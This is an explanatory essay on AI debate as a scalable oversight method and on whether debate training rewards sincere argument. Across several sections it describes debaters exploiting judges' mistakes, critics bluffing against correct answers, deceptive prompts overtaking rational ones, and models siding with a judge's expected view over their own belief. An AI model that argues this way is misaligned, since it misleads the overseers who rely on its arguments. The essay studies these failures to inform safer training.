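# Whether AI debate training produces sincere argument or point-scoring

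## Debate training and what sincere argument means

AI debate is a method for training AI systems on questions whose answers their supervisors cannot easily check. Two AI debaters argue over a question before a judge, and the one that convinces the judge earns the reward. The judge may be a person or another AI model, and it usually knows less or reasons less well than the debaters. Researchers consider debate a method of scalable oversight, which aims to let a weaker supervisor give accurate feedback to a stronger system.

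Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate training at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that a system trained to win debates would learn that the best strategy is to tell the truth and expose falsehoods in its opponent's case. But the reward depends only on the verdict, so a debater could also earn it with bluster or with a mistake hidden too well for the judge to notice. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) still lists the exploitation of judges as an open challenge, while calling debate a promising training method.

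People often confuse whether a debate-trained system answers correctly with whether it argues sincerely. These are separate questions, and the second can't be investigated until sincerity is defined.

### The 2018 proposal

A game begins by showing both debaters a question. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same. The debaters then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge something like "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. If *p* is the probability that the judge picks the first debater, that debater tries to raise *p* and the second tries to lower it. Some later versions scale the reward with the judge's confidence. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*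 (Bowman, 2023) describes a set-up in which a judge who is 75% confident in answer A gives A's debater a small positive reward and B's debater a small negative one.

The 2018 paper's running example is the question of where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali is warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which the judge had not thought of, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. This goes on until one debater no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge sees only one line of argument, not a full list of considerations for and against each place, and relies on the debaters to have steered it to the point that decides the question.

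All this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat it as an empirical claim, which may hold in one setting and fail in another. It is plausible because a lie has to fit with everything else the judge can find out. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, illustrates this with a picture that two people can see but the judge cannot. Alice says, truthfully, that the picture shows a cat, and that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob is arguing for a dog and has to explain the green, so he says it is a blade of grass. Alice answers that there should then be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle too. Bob has to tell another lie to explain why there isn't, and eventually they are arguing about a single pixel, which Alice can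 reveal. In informal games at OpenAI the honest player tended to win. However, the players were people playing for fun, and one pixel could settle the facts in dispute, so the games are better evidence of how the claim could be true than of how often it is true.

The proposal trains debaters with reinforcement learning. The system tries out responses and receives a numerical reward for each, and a training algorithm adjusts it to make well-rewarded responses more likely. In self-play, copies of one model take both roles, so the opponent improves as fast as the debater. The hope is that training reaches an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither debater can gain by changing only its own. In the vacation game, if Alice opens with the second-best destination, a good opponent names the best one and wins, so Alice does best to open with the best one. Irving and colleagues hoped, based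 on an analogy to complexity theory, that in every equilibrium both debaters would try to tell the truth as convincingly as they could. The announcement acknowledged that self-play is not guaranteed to produce optimal play or correct statements.

The debate proposal is mainly about training, though a user could also read a debate to make up their mind. Irving and colleagues write that once training is over, it is enough to stop after the debaters have stated their answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton do this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a 2026 post from Google DeepMind, keeping only the first debater's opening response and discarding the opponent. Bowman hopes to run the whole debate before a human judge when someone needs the most reliable answer available. A person would then be relying on the later turns, so insincere play in them is a different problem than in the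 DeepMind case, where nobody will read those turns and they matter through the reward they produce.

### Rival answers, or one answer and a critic

In the original game, two debaters defend rival answers. In most experiments, the experimenter decides which answer each debater defends. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hired human debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, to argue about science fiction stories that the judges could not read. One debater had to defend the correct answer to a comprehension question and the other an incorrect one, and both could show the judge short quotations from the story. The judges were right 84% of the time.

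The comparison figure was 74%, from consultancy, a condition in which a single expert argues to the judge unopposed and defends the wrong answer half the time. Consultancy stands in for a bad case of ordinary training on human ratings, where raters can't tell true answers from false ones and the model learns to sound right. It makes the resulting deception explicit so that experimenters can measure it.

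In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) introduced open debate, in which one debater, the protagonist, chooses which answer to defend. Its choice is the answer the same model gives when asked directly, and the other debater is assigned the opposite answer. The study used existing models and did not train them to debate. Judges were much better at noticing when a protagonist chose the wrong answer than when a lone consultant did, but they were also somewhat less likely to accept right choices.

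In the other main form of debate, a proposer gives a single answer, a critic attacks it, and a judge decides whether it is correct. Brown-Cohen and Kenton (2026) use this form for mathematics problems, with a language model weaker than the debaters as judge. The judge is frozen, so training changes only the debaters. The proposer can give any solution, but the critic must try to get it rejected.

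### Three conditions for sincere argument

A debater argues sincerely when it believes the position it defends, thinks the reasons it gives are good, and concedes a point when it sees that its opponent has refuted it. A debater can fail any one of these conditions and still meet the other two.

In an invented debate, Alice and Bob argue over whether a town's library opened before 1900. They can both read the town archive, but the judge sees only what they quote from it. The library actually opened in 1902. Alice believes it opened earlier and gives two reasons. The council minutes for 1897 record a ceremony at the site, and an 1898 newspaper lists the opening hours of a public reading room. Bob replies that the ceremony marked the laying of the foundation stone. Alice rereads the minutes, agrees, withdraws that reason, and relies on the newspaper alone. Bob then finds a notice that places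 the reading room in the town hall, and Alice concedes. She argued sincerely throughout, even though her claim was false.

Suppose Alice had already seen the announcement of the 1902 opening, and defends the earlier date only because the rules of the debate require it. Alice still quotes the newspaper, which is real evidence even if other evidence outweighs it, and still withdraws the minutes when Bob explains them. Alice gives fair reasons and concedes promptly but doesn't believe the earlier date is right, which is roughly the position of a scrupulous barrister defending a client they believe is guilty.

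Or suppose Alice believes the earlier date because of the newspaper notice, but expects the judge to find that evidence weak. Alice therefore adds a line about a grand opening from a neighbouring town's minutes, knowing that it concerns a different building, and would drop the line if Bob caught it. Alice believes the conclusion but knows that this reason for it is bad. Even if the quotation is accurate, the argument is insincere because Alice is using it to suggest that the line refers to the building in question.

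The failure to concede is quieter. Alice believes in the earlier date and offers both original reasons in good faith. Bob explains about the foundation stone, and Alice sees that Bob is right, but thinks that the newspaper carries the case anyway and moves on without a word, leaving the judge to go on counting the minutes as evidence. Alice has said nothing false, so a test that compared each statement with Alice's beliefs at the time would find nothing wrong. (If Alice had failed to follow Bob's explanation and gone on citing the minutes, that would be a mistake and not a breach of the condition, which covers only what a debater sees to be refuted.)

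The 2018 game fits this last condition poorly. Irving and colleagues want a debater to lose if it switches its answer. If Alice had responded to Bob's suggestion of Bali by switching from Alaska to Hawaii, instead of raising the passport problem, Bob should win, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. They accept that this rule would be unnatural between people, who learn from each other as they talk, but defend it by arguing that at equilibrium both debaters already have their best arguments. During training the debaters don't yet have them, so one that notices its own mistake halfway through has a reason to keep quiet about it. Even the resignation in the vacation example depends on the debater's prediction of how the judge will decide. A debater that sees it has been refuted, but thinks the judge hasn't noticed, has no reason in the game to resign.

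The paper considers a variant that would weaken this motive, in which each step of the debate has its own pair of agents. The agent speaking at step seven would then gain nothing by defending a lie or mistake from step two. The drawback is that the judge must rate individual statements in the middle of an argument, which may be much harder than deciding who won. The paper also proposes that judges reward a debater that admits ignorance, if it can show that the question is too hard to settle. Without such a rule, a debater with no view either way would have nothing sincere to say.

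### Sincere arguments and correct verdicts

Whether a debater is sincere is a separate question from whether it is right. *Truthful AI* (2021) calls an AI system honest if it says only what it believes, truthful if what it says is always or almost always true, and undeluded if what it believes is always or almost always true. A system that is honest and undeluded will also be truthful, but one that is honest and deluded will sincerely say false things. In a debate, a system told to argue against its own false belief will defend the truth insincerely.

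*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) offers a way to measure the distinction. It defines lying as stating what one knows or believes to be false, intending the listener to accept it as true. It scores honesty by comparing a model's statement with its belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the facts.

In a debate, the judge's verdict adds another way for an argument to be sincere without being correct, or correct without being sincere. The table below uses the library again and covers the winning debater's argument.

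| | Correct verdict (opened in 1902) | Incorrect verdict (opened before 1900) |
|---|---|---|
| **Winner argued sincerely** | Bob believes in the 1902 date, quotes the announcement of the opening, and wins. | Alice takes the 1897 ceremony for the opening and says so in good faith. Bob overlooks the announcement, and Alice wins. |
| **Winner argued insincerely** | Bob believes in the 1902 date but wins with a quotation that Bob knows to be about another library. | Alice has read the announcement, passes the foundation stone off as the opening, and wins. |

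A researcher who records only how often the judge is right sees the columns of this table and not its rows.

Honest error is common enough to matter. In the open debates of Kenton and colleagues, the protagonist's answer was the one the model gave when it was not asked to persuade anyone, which is at least a rough guide to what it believed. That answer was wrong on 12% of questions about a text, 16% of questions without one, and 29% of questions with images, and a sincere protagonist would have argued for it anyway.

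A judge who catches a debater in a false statement may not be able to tell whether it was a mistake or a lie. Michael and colleagues reviewed the debates that their judges got wrong and found that in 8% of them, the debater with the correct answer had been caught saying something false. Some of these debaters had misread the story, but at least one had lied on purpose, thinking that a lie would help the correct side win. In 46% of the wrong verdicts, the debater with the correct answer had failed to bring out important evidence when it was needed, a problem that sincerity would not have fixed.

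Sincerity also doesn't help when both debaters share a mistake. An audience member asked Bowman what happens if two systems are confidently wrong about something that safety depends on, so that one makes a plausible case and the other can't rebut it because it is missing the same piece of theory. Bowman answered that the judge has to check the evidence and the logic, and can't rely on the debaters to catch each other's mistakes. This is a bigger worry in self-play, because copies of one model are likely to have the same gaps.

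### When the protocol assigns the side

An assigned side is a position that the protocol, the rules of the debate, gives a debater to defend regardless of what it believes. If the debater believes the position is false, it cannot meet the first condition of sincerity, which is believing what it argues. It may still argue fairly and concede promptly, like the version of Alice who knew about the 1902 opening.

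In self-play, two copies of one model debate each other. They presumably hold the same view of the question, at least before the argument starts, so when they take opposite sides, at least one must defend something it does not believe. If the sides are assigned at random and the model has a view, each copy argues against that view about half the time.

A debater argues insincerely when it thinks its side is false, whether or not it is. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, object that debate experiments have treated defending an incorrect answer as lying. A debater that believes the wrong answer it defends is not lying. A debater can also defend a correct answer while thinking it is wrong. In the New York University experiment, the "honest" debater was the one assigned the answer that the dataset marked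 as correct, yet in about 3% of their ratings afterwards the debaters judged that answer to be probably or definitely wrong. Someone who disagreed with the answer key and was assigned the "honest" side had to argue against their own reading of the story.

Experimenters still have a good reason to assign sides. Michael and colleagues wanted to know whether judges can find the truth when one debater argues for it and the other against it, so they needed one debater on each side. Irving and colleagues also assigned sides in their only machine experiment. Two programs, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge that could not see the rest. The honest program won 88.9% of the games with six pixels. They reasoned that if honesty beats every liar, a system trained to win will become honest. Assigning a program to lie in order to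 test honesty as a strategy is different from rewarding a system, over thousands of games, for lying well.

In the training game that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, debaters choose what to argue for and may both argue for the same thing. A section headed "No one is forced to lie" contrasts this with legal argument and competitive debating, where debaters are assigned sides. No adversary in the game is rewarded specifically for fooling the human. Irving and colleagues count this as an advantage because nobody knows in advance exactly what fooling the human means, and because the designers avoid training for deception outright. Training with assigned sides loses this advantage, because whenever a debater wins by arguing for something it believes is false, the training algorithm reinforces that behavior.

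Another questioner made much the same objection to Bowman, saying that science gets at the truth through peer review, in which authors defend claims they believe and no one has to argue for something they think is false. Bowman replied that this works among people because we can be fairly confident that someone who chooses to argue for a claim believes it. He did not want to assume that about language models, whose motives may be alien to us, and thought developers were in a situation closer to a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are suspect. He also expected debates on open-ended questions to give models more choice about what to defend.

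The experiment by Carro and colleagues supports his point about choice. They put 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions to four language models, five times each, took each model's most frequent answer as its belief, and reworded the questions to see whether the answer held. They dropped every question on which any model wavered, which left 145. Then they told each model that it would have to persuade a judge, described a judge likely to hold the opposite opinion, and asked it to choose a side. The models often chose the judge's side over their own, but they rarely switched when the judge wasn't described. Carro and colleagues call their measure of belief relatively weak, and repeating a question does show consistency better than conviction. But the contrast between the two conditions doesn't depend much on how belief is defined, because the models' stated positions changed when the only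 added information was about the judge.

Letting debaters choose their side removes the obstacle to the first condition but doesn't ensure that they meet it. A debater that picks the side it expects to win with is as insincere as one forced to argue that side, and its insincerity is harder to spot.

In the same study, all four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they had earlier said they believed. I think this is weak evidence that winning favours sincere argument, partly because of how the debates were judged. The judge, a fifth model, favoured the same side of a question regardless of who defended it in about 84% of its verdicts in debates with simultaneous turns. Debaters that shared the judge's opinions would have looked persuasive for that reason alone. When a different model compared individual arguments without knowing where they came from, it generally found the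 ones that went against the debater's beliefs clearer and more relevant.

In the proposer-critic form, only the critic faces this difficulty. The proposer can always give the answer it believes, but the critic must always argue against it. When the answer is correct and the critic knows it, every attack breaks the first condition, and trained critics do attack correct answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this. They picture the critic as a "highly motivated defense attorney" who makes the strongest case it can whether or not the case is right, and they count its lies as correct operation of the protocol, so long as the proposer's first answer is correct and aligned. This resembles the courtroom from which Irving and colleagues wanted to distinguish their game. Kenton and colleagues had earlier suggested trying a debate in which both sides choose freely and could end up defending the same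 answer, which the 2018 rules already allowed.

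## Searching for the strongest debater as an optimisation problem

A debate protocol turns verdicts into rewards, and training searches for the debater that earns the most reward. In the proposer-critic form, a single formula defines this objective.

Pick a question *q* at random from the training set. The proposer gives an answer *a*, and its policy, written π, is the probability of every answer it might give to every question. The critic then writes a critique *c*, and its policy, κ, is the probability of every critique it might write about that answer. The judge reads all three and returns a score *J*(*q*, *a*, *c*) between 0 and 1, the probability it assigns to the answer being correct. With E standing for the average over questions, answers and critiques, the proposer's expected score is

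*V*(π, κ) = E[ *J*(*q*, *a*, *c*) ]

The proposer tries to raise *V* and the critic tries to lower it, so the search is for the policy π that achieves

max over π of ( min over κ of *V*(π, κ) )

Each proposer policy has some critic that lowers its score the most, and the best proposer policy is the one that scores highest against its own most damaging critic. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate training, describes the proposer as looking for the answer that "survives the strongest critique".

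Let *y*(*q*, *a*) be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Proposal accuracy, the share of the proposer's answers that are correct, is E[*y*(*q*, *a*)]. But *V* contains neither *y* nor any term for what the debaters believe. A correct answer earns more than a wrong one only if the judge can tell them apart, either unaided or with the critic's help.

Irving and colleagues describe AlphaZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing itself, as a debate system in which the rules of Go replace the human judge. The rules determine the winner without error, so a program that wins more games is better at Go. But a debater that wins more debates may have better arguments, or it may have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict human verdicts and using it to judge most of the debates. The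 debaters can then exploit the model's prediction errors as well as the mistakes it copied from people.

Arcadia Alignment points out that proposals can become more accurate even if a flawed judge doesn't improve, as long as its scores are informative on average. The result depends on how those scores rank the answers the search finds, and different search methods find different answers.

The experimenter also decides which policies the search can consider. Arcadia Alignment's prompts instruct the critic not to concede that the answer is correct, and the proposer, when it replies, not to concede that the answer is wrong. These instructions rule out the third condition of sincere argument, conceding what one sees to be refuted, before selection begins.

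### Best-of-n selection

The simplest search leaves the model as it is. The experimenter samples *n* answers to a question and keeps the one that the judge scores highest. To calculate what this does, take a pool of *N* answers with different scores and rank them, so that the highest-scoring answer has rank *N* and the lowest has rank 1. Draw *n* times from the pool at random, putting each answer back before the next draw. The answer of rank *r* is the best one drawn with probability

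(*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ

The first term is the probability that every draw has rank *r* or lower. The second is the probability that every draw has a rank below *r*. Their difference is the probability that the answer of rank *r* was drawn and no higher-ranked answer was.

Here is an invented pool of five answers, with no critic yet.

| Answer | Judge's score | Correct? | Chance of selection, *n* = 1 | Chance of selection, *n* = 5 |
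|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | No | 20% | 67.2% |
| B | 0.8 | Yes | 20% | 25.0% |
| C | 0.6 | Yes | 20% | 6.8% |
| D | 0.5 | Yes | 20% | 1.0% |
| E | 0.3 | No | 20% | 0.03% |

As *n* goes from 1 to 5, the mean score of the selected answer rises from 0.62 to about 0.85, while accuracy falls from 60% to about 33%. At *n* = 2, the mean score has already risen to 0.74, but accuracy is still exactly 60%. Accuracy then drops to 50% at *n* = 3 and 41% at *n* = 4, and with enough draws the method would pick answer A nearly every time. On average, the judge scores right answers (0.63) slightly higher than wrong ones (0.60), but hard selection depends on the top of the ranking, where the judge makes its worst mistake.

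Suppose a critic explains what is wrong with answer A, and the judge lowers A's score to 0.4 but leaves the other four scores unchanged. The method now picks a wrong answer only if all five draws land on A or E, which has a probability of (2/5)⁵, or about 1%. Accuracy at *n* = 5 is therefore about 99%. The proposer's mean score falls to 0.73, so accuracy can be much higher even when the proposer wins less often.

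But the critic is rewarded just as much for lowering the score of a right answer as for lowering that of a wrong one. Suppose it has a stock objection that sounds equally damaging to any answer and takes 0.3 off every score in the original table. The order of the answers doesn't change, so accuracy at *n* = 5 stays at 33%, and the only effect is to lower the proposer's win rate. A critic that bluffs more skilfully could reduce accuracy. Suppose it makes the genuine objection to A, which lowers A's score to 0.4, and also raises spurious objections that take 0.45 off each right answer. B falls to 0.35, C to 0.15 and D to 0.05, so A ranks first again. Accuracy at *n* = 5 is now 26%, compared with 33% without a critic.

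The critic's reward favours bluffing over honest criticism here. The honest critic held the proposer to a mean score of 0.73, and the bluffing critic held it to 0.38. A search for the strongest critic by this measure would choose the bluffer, unless the judge detected the bluffs or the proposer had a chance to answer them.

A critic can also deserve to win but give a bad reason. Arcadia Alignment published a debate about a program that was supposed to compute the average length of a random walk. The critique that drove the judge's score to zero claimed that the right output for a small test case was 4. The right output is 5 and the program gave 6, so the critique was right that the program was wrong but gave an incorrect correction.

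Arcadia Alignment applies best-of-n selection to both sides. It samples 50 answers to each question and 50 critiques of each answer, and has the judge score every pair. For each answer, it ranks the critiques by how far they lower the score and uses the formula to calculate the answer's expected score against a best-of-*m* critic. It then ranks the answers by those expected scores and applies the formula again for the proposer. The experimenter can raise *n* and *m* separately to see the effect of each, without sampling anything new. The method gets expensive as debates get longer. With 20 replies to every critique, one question takes about 52,500 calls to the debating model, which cost around $500 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. In some of these 2026 experiments, selecting answers by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy, much as in the table above.

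Best-of-n can only select from what the model already produces. On one programming question, even the strongest critiques in the pool contained no working counterexample, so there was no good critique to select. The model also doesn't learn anything from one question that it can use on the next. Arcadia Alignment gives this as a limit of its method, because training might favour a way of hacking the judge that works on every question, which selection within single questions wouldn't reveal.

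### Training on won and lost debates

Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In a round of self-play, the model answers a batch of questions as proposer and attacks the answers as critic, and the judge scores the results. The training algorithm compares each score with a baseline *b*, for instance the average score on that question. In the simplest version, it then changes the proposer's weights in proportion to

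( *J*(*q*, *a*, *c*) − *b* ) × ∇ log π(*a* | *q*)

The second factor is the direction in which a small change to the weights makes the answer more likely. The update makes an answer more likely if it scored above the baseline and less likely if it scored below. The critic's update has the opposite sign, because the critic gains when the score falls. The updated model then plays both roles in the next round.

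Over many rounds, reinforcement learning can build up skills that the original model almost never showed, which best-of-n can't do. But an update can only reinforce something the model has tried, so a winning line of argument that never comes up in the sampled debates earns no reward. Trainers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, which helps keep the text from degenerating into whatever the scorer rewards. But the penalty also keeps the model from learning strategies that are very unlike its original behaviour.

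The search is also difficult because each debater's opponent changes during training. Irving and colleagues hoped that training would be stable near an equilibrium, but described a way it could be unstable. Once the debaters learn to be honest, they no longer encounter lies and forget how to counter them, so a debater that happens to lie again wins. Training could therefore reach honest play and then leave it, even if an honest equilibrium exists.

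Preference training also changes the weights, but it learns from comparisons. The trainer collects debates, has the judge decide them, and stores pairs of speeches, one of which did better than the other. A common version, direct preference optimisation, calculates the ratio of each speech's probability under the current model to its probability under the starting model. It then adjusts the weights to raise that ratio for the preferred speech relative to the rejected one. The model doesn't need to generate new debates during these updates, so the method uses less compute than reinforcement learning and is usually more stable.

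The drawback is that the model learns only from debates already collected. As it improves, those debates increasingly show a weaker version of itself arguing against weaker opponents, and they may not contain a good reply to its new tactics. Trainers can collect fresh debates from time to time, which brings the method closer to self-play. If each training pair consists of the winner and the loser of the same debate, the winner may have had the easier side, and the model may learn which kinds of claim to defend instead of how to defend them. Comparing two speeches made for the same side at the same point in a debate avoids this.

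### Evolving the instructions

A search can also change only the debaters' prompts and leave the model's weights fixed. Reedi evolved debate prompts this way in *Optimizing LLMs for Persuasion Improves Generalization*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Groningen. The population started with 35 prompts, five from each of seven families, including rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. The debates followed the set-up of Michael and colleagues, in which only the debaters could read the story. Each debater argued both sides, so that getting the easier side wouldn't count as skill.

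The results gave every prompt an Elo rating, a measure of strength from chess. If two prompts have ratings *R*₁ and *R*₂, the first should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*₂ − *R*₁)/400))

For 20 generations, Reedi removed the lower-rated half of each family of prompts after each tournament and had a language model write variations on the rest. The exception was a family of deliberately inept prompts, from which Reedi removed the better ones to check that the ratings measured something. That family's average rating fell below 200, as expected.

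In one run, with a 7-billion-parameter model and 100 questions, the rationality family improved fastest and reached an average rating of over 750 by generation 16, but the deception family overtook it in the last two generations. A researcher who had stopped at generation 16 would have reported that rational argument wins. Two generations of a single run are also too little evidence to conclude that deception wins in the end, but they show that the leading tactic can change late in a search.

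In another run, with ten questions, prompts with higher ratings also led the judge to more correct verdicts on questions outside the training set, with a correlation of 0.892. The inept prompts may inflate this correlation, since they should do badly on both measures. The correlation also doesn't show that the stronger prompts produced sincere argument.

Reedi also ran tournaments that rewarded both debaters together when the judge picked the correct answer, rather than rewarding each debater for winning. This puts *y* directly into the objective. Prompts evolved to win lost less accuracy on new questions than prompts evolved for correct answers, with a gap between training and test questions up to 13.94% smaller. So including truth in the objective didn't guarantee a strategy that carried over to new questions. With so few training questions (between 3 and 100), prompts may have become fitted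 to the particular answers.

Prompt evolution changes only a model's instructions, so it can't find skills that would require a change in the weights. Reedi's version also kept the families apart, which prevented an early favourite from crowding out the rest but made it harder to find a strategy that combined, say, careful reasoning with a well-timed appeal to authority.

### Playing earlier versions against later ones

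The win rate in self-play doesn't show when to stop training, because two identical debaters in a symmetrical game each win half their debates, whether they are novices or experts. If every round of training added 100 points to a debater's Elo rating, its win rate against its current self would stay at 50%. Against the version from four rounds earlier, which would be 400 points weaker, it would win about 91% of the time.

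In the proposer-critic form, the two roles differ, so the score can settle at any level. It can still hide progress in the same way, as these invented scores for the proposer show.

| | Early critic | Late critic |
|---|---|---|
| **Early proposer** | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| **Late proposer** | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Ordinary self-play would produce only the two scores of 0.60, where each proposer meets the critic from the same stage of training, so training would appear to have achieved nothing. The other two cells show that the proposer and the critic have both become much stronger. To get these scores, the trainer saves copies of the model during training and later plays old proposers against new critics and new proposers against old critics. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also compared versions across training.

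Testing a debater against a single earlier version isn't enough to show progress, because versions can beat one another in a cycle. Suppose version B beats version A by quoting more evidence, version C beats B by casting doubt on its quotations, and A beats C by making an argument that needs no quotations. If the trainer compares each version only with the one before it, training that cycles from A to B to C and back to A will look like steady progress. Testing against versions from many stages of training reveals the cycle.

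Even a full table shows the trainer only how strong the debaters are when this judge picks the winner. The critic from late in training might be finding more real flaws, or it might have learned to bluff better.

### A debate scored by an algorithm

In *Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I*, Bricman, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues tried to do without a judge that reads the debate and forms an opinion. The book-length work, which Bricman and Feeney (2023) announced on the forum LessWrong, aimed to automate the search for truth. It starts from the idea, found in argumentation theory, that a position is reasonable if no opponent has a strategy that undermines it. Taken literally, that would let an opponent win by contradicting everything, so the opponent's own position must also be coherent.

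The scoring algorithm, ArgRank, measures this with a network. Each statement in the debate is a node, and an arrow runs from every statement to every other. A language model trained for natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence implies or contradicts another) gives each arrow a weight, from 0 if the first statement strongly attacks the second to 1 if it strongly supports it, with 0.5 for no clear relation. ArgRank then runs PageRank, the algorithm Google originally used to rank web pages. Every statement starts with some authority, which PageRank repeatedly redistributes along the arrows until the values settle. A statement ends with high authority if other statements with high authority support it. Each side's score comes from the average authority of its statements.

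Bricman and colleagues trained a debater, DebateGPT, on this score. They had one model write all the sides of a debate, scored the sides with ArgRank, and updated the model to favour the statements of high-scoring sides. They then discarded the debates and generated new ones. They varied the number of sides and rounds, and added neutral statements of fact to some debates, which belonged to no side but counted in the network. They also varied the rewards. A side with a score of 0.8 against an opponent's 0.2 might receive 1.1 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.82, which gives it a small extra incentive to lower its opponent's score. In debates with more than two sides, weights like these could make some of them allies.

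The book also explains how this search is supposed to make progress. Nearly all the model's statements in the first round use its ordinary level of reasoning, but a few happen to use slightly better reasoning and win. The update makes the better reasoning more common. Since the model also plays the opponents, they soon reason better too, and winning requires a further improvement. However, "better" here can only mean better at scoring with ArgRank. Bricman and colleagues themselves recall an experiment in which B. F. Skinner fed hungry pigeons at random. Some happened to be turning round when the food came, and they kept turning whenever they were hungry, though turning did not bring the food. A debater could likewise pick up useless habits of argument from debates it won for other reasons.

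The book mentions a local optimum only in connection with the scorer. If a future ArgRank relied on the model's own judgement of which statements support each other, its outlook might shrink into a "claustrophobic local optimum of rigidity". The worry is that the standard of good argument could narrow, but a debater can also get stuck in a local optimum when the standard doesn't change.

Bricman and colleagues expect DebateGPT to behave like a lawyer, making the best case for whichever side it is playing regardless of the merits, and write that they are "not necessarily bothered by deceptive parties". They expect some deception when one model argues every side, but count on true positions being easier to defend, even deceptively. They do suggest bringing belief into the reward, using other researchers' method for estimating from a model's internal activity whether it takes a statement to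 be true. ArgRank could use these estimates as the starting authority of each statement, which would give a side an advantage for saying what the model believes. This proposal comes closer than anything else in the book to rewarding the first condition of sincere argument, but they didn't build it.

ArgRank agreed with the majority of three human evaluators on 54% of 35 debates, hardly better than chance, while a method in which people encoded the arguments by hand agreed on 80%. ArgRank did poorly partly because the inference models couldn't reliably tell valid arguments from fallacies with a similar form, and the largest of them did no better than chance at this.

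In a test by Bricman and colleagues, the final DebateGPT won 59% of 64 debates against the model it started from. This is the right kind of test, but two equally good debaters would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in six. If ArgRank also picked the winners, as seems likely, the result shows at most that the model got better at getting high ArgRank scores, which people mostly didn't agree with.

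A better scorer would still leave a gap between winning and truth, as Bricman and colleagues recognise in the book's last chapter. They treat a claim as true if and only if there is no coherent challenge to it. One direction is easy to accept, since a successful challenge to a claim is a reason to think it false. The other direction requires every false claim to have a coherent challenge. They base this on the principle of sufficient reason, the doctrine that there is a reason for everything, which they defend but admit they haven't proved. Even if every false claim has a challenge, somebody still has to find it, so they propose measuring how defensible a position is by the smallest multiple of the defender's resources that a challenger would need to beat it. A false claim could score very well on that measure if its flaw were hard enough to find.

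They also question the hope that inconsistencies will expose liars. They suggest that a powerful enough debater could invent an entire world in which its false claim holds, and never contradict itself. ArgRank mainly measures how statements fit together, so it would have little basis for penalising such a debater unless the neutral facts happened to conflict with the invented world. As a remedy, they propose giving the debaters access to the relevant parts of the real world.

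This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training could produce a debater that looks only for the kinds of reasons its scorer rewards, finds many of them, and is sincerely convinced by them.

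## When the best way to win is to argue honestly

Suppose training produced the strongest possible debaters, and both played perfectly. Real training may never get there, but the case matters because better training would not help if the best possible debater were a liar. Theorists can also prove things about perfect play, and they have found conditions under which the correct answer wins. The earliest result requires debaters with unlimited computing power, and later work has tried to reduce that requirement.

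### How a short debate can settle a huge question

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. Computer scientists consider such programs practical, unlike programs whose running time doubles with every extra symbol.

Without debaters, this judge can answer only the questions it can work out alone, which make up the class P. A single debater who presents evidence extends the judge's reach to NP, the questions where a "yes" may be hard to find but is easy to check, such as whether a school timetable without clashes exists. If a second debater can reply, the judge can settle whether Alice has a statement *x* that survives every possible reply *y* from Bob. With *H* for the judge's verdict on a question *q*, this is

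∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

where ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Each extra turn adds another ∃ or ∀. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Deciding who wins a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves is one such problem. The 2018 theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer.

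The paper's example is counting the primes up to some enormous number. The judge can test one number quickly but can't test them all. In a small version, Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, but there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to split the range in half and give a count for each half, and the two counts must add up to her total. At least one of them is therefore wrong, and Bob disputes it. Alice then splits the disputed half.

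| Round | Alice's counts | True counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–7: four; 8–15: three | four; two | 8–15 |
| 2 | 8–11: one; 12–15: two | one; one | 12–15 |
| 3 | 12–13: one; 14–15: one | one; none | 14–15 |
| 4 | 14: not prime; 15: prime | not prime; not prime | 15 |

The judge adds up a few small numbers, checks that 15 is 3 × 5, and rules against Alice. The debate takes four rounds for sixteen numbers and would take only a hundred for 2¹⁰⁰. Alice could have won only by opening with the true count, six. She could then have given the true count for every half, and Bob would have had no way to win.

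The theorem depends on several assumptions that real debates don't meet. Bob has to know which half contains the false count, and the fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes time that grows roughly as 2^(*n*/2) for *n*-bit numbers, so the theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. It also assumes that both play optimally, that the question has a precise answer, and that the judge follows a procedure suited to the problem and makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues describe a similar halving argument for simulations, in which the debaters narrow their dispute to a single time step, but it works only for simulations without randomness. They call these results analogies and don't expect machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

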